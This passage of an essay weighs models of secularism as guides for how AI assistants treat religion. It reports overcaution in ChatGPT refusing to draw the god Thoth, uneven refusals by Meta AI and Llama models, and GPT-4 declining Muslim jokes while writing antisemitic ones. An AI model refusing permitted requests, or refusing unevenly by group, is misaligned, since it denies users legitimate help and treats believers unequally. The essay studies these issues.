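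A similar row broke out in India in 2024 over Meta AI's jokes about the gods Ram and Vishnu. Some users reported that it refused to joke about Muhammad, while others posted screenshots of such jokes. In *About offensive AI outputs*, Pahwa (2024) tried such requests and found that the assistant sometimes wrote a joke and sometimes did not.

Inconsistency of this kind makes single screenshots weak evidence of unequal treatment. If an assistant refuses 30% of joke requests at random, whoever the figure is, a user who asks once about Krishna and once about Muhammad has a 21% chance (0.7 × 0.3) of getting the Krishna joke and a refusal for Muhammad. A proper test repeats each request many times. With 100 attempts for each figure, 30 refusals for one and 50 for the other would be strong evidence of unequal treatment, but 3 and 5 refusals out of 10 would show very little.

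Researchers have found uneven refusals in other tasks. *Divine LLaMAs* (2024) tested which emotions Meta's Llama models associated with people of different religions. The smaller Llama 3 model refused 7.70% of the requests about Jews and 7.39% of those about Muslims, the groups with the highest rates. The older Llama 2 models refused such requests more often but hardly ever refused those about non-religious people. These models are now out of date, and the task did not involve jokes.

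*Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) distinguishes between outright refusals, refusals that suggest another kind of humour, and jokes that silently replace the one the user requested. A developer who counts only outright refusals could miss that an assistant bluntly refuses to joke about one figure but politely changes the subject for another.

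Jokes about revered figures should also be tested separately from jokes about their followers. Ynetnews' *ChatGPT avoids Muslim jokes, but antisemitic ones are fine* reported that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, refused to write jokes about Muslims but wrote jokes about Jews, some with antisemitic stereotypes. By the Rabat standard, this is a more serious fault than the joke about Krishna, because human-rights law protects believers rather than beliefs.

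Refusing every request that might offend a religion would be even-handed, but it would soon become absurd. In March 2025 a user reported that ChatGPT would not draw Thoth, an ancient Egyptian god, because the image might offend modern worshippers (Fudzilla, *ChatGPT hamstrung by hypersensitive terms and conditions*, 2025).

English law would allow the assistant to write a gentle joke about any of the four figures for a user in London, or to decline them all. If a user in Lahore asks for a joke about Muhammad, the assistant should decline and explain that Pakistani law can impose the death penalty even for a private message. Without that explanation, the user might get the joke from another assistant.

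## One default for the world, several, or none

A user in London and a user in Lahore should get different replies when they ask for a joke about Muhammad, because only the user in Lahore risks execution. That difference in risk doesn't mean that everything an assistant says about religion should vary by country. A developer could apply one existing model of secularism everywhere, follow the local model in each country, or let users choose. It could also pursue the same goals everywhere by different means, set only minimum requirements, or follow a profession's ethics instead of a state's rules.

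Four people who don't fit neatly into one country's arrangements help to test these options:

- An Egyptian engineer has moved to Lyon and writes to the assistant in Arabic.
- A teacher in Dakar, Senegal, writes to it in French.
- A Coptic Christian in Cairo wants a divorce that her church does not allow.
- A Bahá'í in Cairo follows a faith that the Egyptian state banned under President Nasser.

The two people in Cairo live under laws that Mahmood (2016) describes in *Religious Difference in a Secular Age*. Egypt leaves Christian family law to the churches, and its courts let Bahá'ís hold their beliefs in private but uphold the ban on practising their religion in public.

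### Exporting one model

A developer that applied one model everywhere would have a single set of rules to publish, test and defend. People whose own governments treat them worst would gain the most. An AI that followed laïcité would give the Bahá'í the same standing as any Muslim and tell the Coptic woman that she is free to leave her church. Advocates of particular models also recommend them abroad. In Seminar's *Should Europe learn from Indian secularism?*, Bhargava calls secularism "the best bet" for dealing with growing religious diversity, and he means India's version.

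Like Kuru, Charles Taylor traces each model to one society's history, and he objects to treating any of them as a general answer. Taylor (2010) argues in *The Meaning of Secularism* that France's struggle with the Catholic Church left the idea that laïcité was about controlling religion. American neutrality at first applied mainly among Protestants. In the 1830s Justice Joseph Story could still argue that Christianity "ought to receive encouragement from the state", and in 1890 the constitutions of 37 of the 42 states acknowledged God's authority. A developer that applied American separation worldwide would have to decide which period's version to use.

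Taylor uses the word "fetishization" for treating an arrangement, such as the wall of separation, as the goal and forgetting its purpose. The example of the teacher in Dakar shows the problem. Senegal, like France, is a secular republic, but it helps organise the pilgrimage to Mecca. An assistant as reserved about religion as a French official would seem colder there than in Lyon.

### Following the local model

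The best argument for local models of secularism is self-government. France bans headscarves for pupils in state schools, some German states let pupils wear them but not teachers, and Britain leaves the decision to individual schools. Taylor reads these rules partly as different balances between religious liberty and the neutrality of public institutions. The people who live under these rules have at least as good a claim to choose that balance as a company in California.

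It is hard to tell whose rules are local to a user. If the assistant goes by the engineer's location, it treats him as a French town hall would, although he might turn first to a mosque after a death. If it goes by his language, it treats him as a resident of a country he has left, perhaps because of its religious rules. Language is an even worse guide for the teacher, since people write French in Lyon, Montreal and Dakar, under three different arrangements. English has the same problem, since people use it in India, Nigeria and the United States.

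Some local models are unjust. Egyptian law lets Christians convert to Islam but does not let Muslims convert to Christianity. An assistant that copied this rule would help a Copt who asked for help converting but refuse a Muslim, and it would not treat the Bahá'í faith as an option for either. A developer can avoid this by having the assistant adapt what it reports about the law to the user's country, but not which choices it is willing to discuss. If the assistant guesses the country wrongly, the user can then see the mistake and correct it.

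### Letting users choose

Many of these problems disappear if users decide for themselves. The engineer could ask for Islamic advice, his neighbour could turn off religious content, and the developer would not have to judge either of them. Kintzler and Modood could both accept this, since nobody assigns the user to a community and religious help is available to whoever wants it.

A settings menu helps only people who open it, so the developer still has to choose a default for everyone else. The two users in Cairo also show that a setting can restrict or expose the person who chooses it. Suppose the Coptic woman selected "Coptic Orthodox" years ago, when she was happily married. If the assistant now gives only her church's answer, her old choice works against her, and if she shares the account with her husband, changing the setting could alert him. For the Bahá'í, choosing his religion from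 a list would create a record that he belongs to a banned faith.

A chosen perspective should affect the voice and content of an answer without hiding legal rights, dangers or the existence of other views. A Catholic assistant can explain why the church opposes divorce and still tell a frightened wife how to reach a shelter. Users also need to be able to ask for a perspective in one conversation without the assistant storing their choice.

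### Shared ends, varying means

Taylor derives secularism from three goals, which he matches to the motto of the French Revolution. Nobody should be coerced in religion or basic belief (liberty), people of all beliefs should be equal (equality), and every outlook should be heard when a society decides what it stands for (fraternity). He adds a possible fourth, harmony between people who disagree. Because the goals can conflict and circumstances differ, he expects different countries to pursue them in different ways.

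His account rests on what Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same political principles for different reasons. A follower of Kant defends the right to life by pointing to the dignity of rational beings, a utilitarian by pointing to suffering and joy, and a Christian by saying that God made humans in his image. The state upholds the right without endorsing any of these reasons.

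Taylor contrasts overlapping consensus with two older ways of ending religious conflict, which First Things' *Two Modes of Secularism* summarises. One relies on beliefs that all Christians, or all theists, share. The other, which he associates with the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, builds an ethic without reference to religion. Replies to the grief request could resemble either. "Your father is with God" relies on a belief that atheists and many Buddhists don't share. Advice limited to sleep and counselling resembles the independent ethic, and believers may find it thin. A reply based on overlapping consensus would offer everyone the same care and let each mourner connect it to their own reasons.

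The ends of secularism apply wherever the user is, so they still apply to the engineer after a move to Lyon or in a conversation in Arabic. The philosopher Bilgrami (2011) argues in *Secularism* that Taylor has changed how people justify and implement secularism but not what the word means. Even if that is right, developers most need help with justification and implementation.

Taylor's third goal, that all groups be heard, is the weak point in applying his model to an AI assistant. He thinks a principle imposed from above wrongs the people left out of the discussion, so the groups concerned have to negotiate the details. Citizens can do this through elections, courts and parliaments, but an assistant's users have no such forum. A developer that announced Taylor's goals and then settled every conflict between them in private would be excluding people in the way he criticises.

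### Minimal secularism

In her chapter *Secularism*, Cécile Laborde argues that neutrality between "conceptions of the good" is too vague to settle real disputes, and that theorists should ask which feature of religion matters in each dispute. A religion can be a complete code for living, a mark of a vulnerable group, or a source of reasons that outsiders cannot assess. Each feature leads to one standard, and she considers a state that meets all three secular enough.

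| Standard | What a state may not do | What an assistant's developer would avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Personal liberty | Enforce a code on sexuality, family, food, work or dress | Pressing users to follow or abandon such a code |
| Equal inclusion | Imply that some citizens have higher standing than others | Treating one religion, or unbelief, as the normal case |
| Accessible reasons | Justify laws by reasons that other citizens cannot understand and debate, such as God's will | Defending a default on the ground that a doctrine is true |

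None of the standards applies only to religion. Ethnic nationalism can violate equal inclusion, and an official who justified a law by a private experience would fail the test of accessible reasons. Accessible reasons can also be religious, because some religious arguments rest on facts or ethics that anyone can discuss. Citizens may argue however they like, since only the state has to give accessible reasons. Similarly, a developer would have to give the public accessible reasons for its default, but the assistant could still give a Catholic user Catholic reasons when she asked for them.

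Laborde thinks England's establishment and India's recognition of religious minorities may do as well by these standards as French or American separation, while most states that make religious law supreme fail them. Applying the standards in Cairo also leads to clear answers. Personal liberty includes a real right to leave an all-encompassing religious community, so the assistant should tell the Coptic woman what leaving her marriage or her church would involve. Equal inclusion means it should discuss the Bahá'í faith as it discusses Islam, but add a warning about the law.

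The standards are less useful for the grief request. An assistant could meet all three whether it never mentioned religion to mourners, always mentioned it, or asked first. Laborde meant the theory to be incomplete and leaves such questions to each society's politics, but a company has no such politics. The standards are also liberal, and Indonesia's Constitutional Court, which has said that human rights there are not liberal, would not accept personal liberty as Laborde defines it. A developer can still adopt the standards, but it should defend them as its own commitment rather than as beliefs everyone already shares.

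### The librarian, the doctor and the chaplain

Some professionals already help strangers of every belief, one at a time, without governing anyone. Their rules may therefore suit an assistant better than a constitution does.

Librarians find material on any side of a question and, under the American Library Association's code of ethics, are expected to protect readers' privacy. Britain's General Medical Council forbids doctors to express personal beliefs in ways that exploit a patient's vulnerability. Some American doctors take a short "spiritual history", asking whether a patient has a faith, how much it matters, and whether it should affect the patient's care. Hospital chaplains go furthest, raising spiritual questions as part of the job, but their professional codes forbid them to press a religion on patients.

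This approach works well for the four people. A good doctor in Lyon doesn't infer the engineer's needs from his Arabic, because asking is easy. A librarian could give the Coptic woman both her church's current teaching and the history her bishops might not mention. Confidentiality matters most to the Bahá'í, and none of the models made for states provides it.

The three professions would still answer the grief request differently. A librarian would probably look up what the user asked for, a doctor might ask one question about faith, and a chaplain would expect to discuss it. An assistant can fill all three roles within ten minutes, so its developer has to decide which role fits which request. A mourner who describes sleeplessness and distress seems more like a doctor's patient than a library reader, which favours briefly asking what has helped her before.

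Professional ethics also depends on institutions that AI assistants lack. A medical council can strike off a doctor who preaches to patients, and a chaplain answers to both a hospital and a religious body. An assistant's developer usually writes its code of conduct, judges breaches and decides whether to disclose them. Assistants can borrow good conversational habits from the professions, but doing so does not make their developers accountable.

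### Mahmood's objection

Saba Mahmood raised a more basic doubt, which applies even to careful forms of secularism. She argued that secular states shape religion even in protecting religious liberty, because officials must decide what religion is and where it belongs, and believers then adapt to the decision.

Mahmood's main example is Egypt's separate family laws, which she traces to the modern division between public and private life rather than to ancient Islamic rule, as many people do. That division put religion, sexuality and the family together on the private side, and family law became the main place where a religious community could preserve its identity. The Coptic Church now treats its ban on divorce as inseparable from Christian doctrine, although in earlier centuries it allowed divorce in various circumstances. On this account, the modern state helped create the Coptic woman's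 difficulty.

In *Secularism's Fault*, Georgetown law professor Abu-Odeh (2017) replies that every legal order reshapes lives. Without separation of religion and state, unbelievers might have to veil or pretend to fast. She argues that liberty always takes the form of rules, so the rules within religious liberty don't contradict it. Abu-Odeh also argues that Egypt's family law is not secular, since it obliges people to marry under the religion they were born into. She expects that many Egyptians would choose civil marriage if they could.

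Abu-Odeh has the better argument about Egypt, since a civil option would help the Coptic woman more than any history of the public and private spheres. But Mahmood's objection still has some force against AI assistants. Even "Do you have a faith?" presents religion as a belief that a person has or lacks. A Japanese mourner who keeps an altar for her ancestors might say no and hear nothing more about ritual. A question such as "Are there customs, people or places your family turns to after a death?" presumes less. Any question will influence how some users think about their lives, but Mahmood did not want to abolish secularism, only for people to understand its effects well enough to reduce the harm.

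### A weighted average and fifteen groups

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in a September 2025 interview that ChatGPT should reflect a "weighted average" of humanity's moral view. He admitted that nobody could get this balance perfectly right (Fortune, 2025). Altman said that philosophers and ethicists inform OpenAI's rules but he and the board make the final decision, and he told the interviewer to hold him accountable.

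Averaging works better for quantities than for moral views. If 50 people think a daughter should inherit half of her brother's share and 50 think she should inherit the same as he does, the average is three-quarters of his share, which none of them supports. The weights are also hard to choose, because a faith's share of the world's population can differ greatly from its share of religious requests to ChatGPT, as Hinduism's does.

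The anthropologist Webb Keane criticises such schemes for assuming that companies can extract a set of principles from religion. He told the Associated Press, for Fauria's *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion* (2026), that this approach will favour some traditions and distort others. He associates the idea of religion as a rule book with scriptural religions, in practice Judaism, Christianity and Islam. Tomoko Masuzawa, a scholar of religious studies, told the agency that people who practised what are now called Hinduism and Buddhism did not see them as clearly bounded traditions before European scholars arrived. Paolo Carozza, a member of Meta's Oversight Board, fears that AI will mix traditions together until it "makes sense of none of it".

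Anthropic has consulted religious groups directly. beSpacific's *Anthropic Asks Christian Leaders for Help Steering Claude's Spiritual Development* quotes a Washington Post report on a March 2026 summit with Christian leaders, which Anthropic described as the first of a series. Anthropic and OpenAI later met Sikh, Hindu, Jewish and Latter-day Saint representatives, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Has Added Several More Religions*. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) says the company has consulted more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. It was looking for ideas about how good character forms, and says it does not want to align Claude with any one tradition's worldview. One session led to an experiment in which Claude could call up a short reminder of its ethical commitments during a task, which markedly reduced misbehaviour in several internal tests.

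This answers part of Keane's criticism, because asking how people become good is different from collecting rules. Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher at Notre Dame who attended one meeting, told Fauria that she was impressed by how rigorously the company engaged with religion. But the company has not published a list of the groups, so outsiders cannot tell which traditions are missing. Meetings with clergy and scholars also tend to leave out dissenters, a complaint Bhargava made about European governments' dealings with Muslim leaders. For example, a Coptic bishop and a Coptic woman seeking a divorce would give a company different advice.

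In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a critique written at Anthropic's request, Rabbi Mois Navon asks whose values Claude should have and suggests the seven Noahide laws, which Jewish tradition regards as binding on all humanity. He treats them only as a foundation and wants compassion beyond the letter of the law. But the seven include bans on idolatry and blasphemy, and some interpreters would count Hindu worship of images as idolatry, so even a minimum intended for everyone can exclude a large part of the world.

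The Geneva-based Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities brought religious leaders together with staff from Anthropic and OpenAI in New York in spring 2026 for the first "Faith-AI Covenant" meeting, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). IBTimes UK's *New York Hosts Inaugural Faith-AI Covenant Roundtable* lists Beijing, Bengaluru, Nairobi and Paris among the cities planned for later meetings. CEFE-AI, the university consortium behind the AllFaith benchmark, has suggested that AI could support people in their religious identity, connect them to their communities and protect religious freedom. These aims can conflict, since protecting the religious freedom of a user thinking of converting may mean helping her leave the community the assistant would otherwise connect her to.

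### The models side by side

The table shows how a public assistant would probably reply under each model, with models that lead to similar replies grouped together. The Quebec dispute is left out because it concerns an assistant's appearance more than its answers.

| Request | French laïcité, American separationism | English moderate secularism, American equal treatment | Indian principled distance | Official lists of religions in Indonesia and China | Where they converge |
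|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grief | Practical help; religion only if the user raises it | Practical help, with religious and non-religious support | Either, with attention to pressure from relatives | Practical help; any religious help comes from recognised bodies | All offer practical help and will answer a mourner who asks how to arrange a funeral. |
| Conversion | Her legal rights; no verdict | Her rights, and people to talk to on both sides | Her rights, and protection from pressure | Moves between recognised religions; only China accepts having none | All let an adult change religion in at least some cases. |
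| Inheritance | The law, without a ruling on doctrine | The law, and what the tradition teaches | The law, her options and the arguments of reformers | The law, which gives many Indonesian Muslim daughters half a son's share | All tell the daughter what the law gives her. |
| Joke | Any of the figures, or none | Any of the figures, or none | No mockery; differences only for a stated reason | Decline | None defends mocking one faith's figure while protecting the others without a reason. |

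The last column is short, but it rules out some current assistant behavior. An assistant that jokes about Krishna but refuses to joke about Jesus fails under every model of secularism, as does one that explains classical Islamic inheritance shares to a daughter in Marseille without mentioning French law. A developer could correct both faults without settling any dispute about secularism.

Agreement ends when a reply must treat some options as real and leave others out. The Bahá'í faith is treated as an ordinary religion in London but is banned in Cairo. If a Bahá'í in Cairo asks where he can find other believers, an assistant cannot satisfy both him and the Egyptian government. Taylor's goals and Laborde's standards both favour the believer.

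The conflict over the grief request is harder to resolve, even though it involves no persecution. Mourners who want opposite things may send the same message, so any default will disappoint some of them. A gentle question is probably the least bad choice, but it still imposes on a mourner who has spent years getting away from religion.
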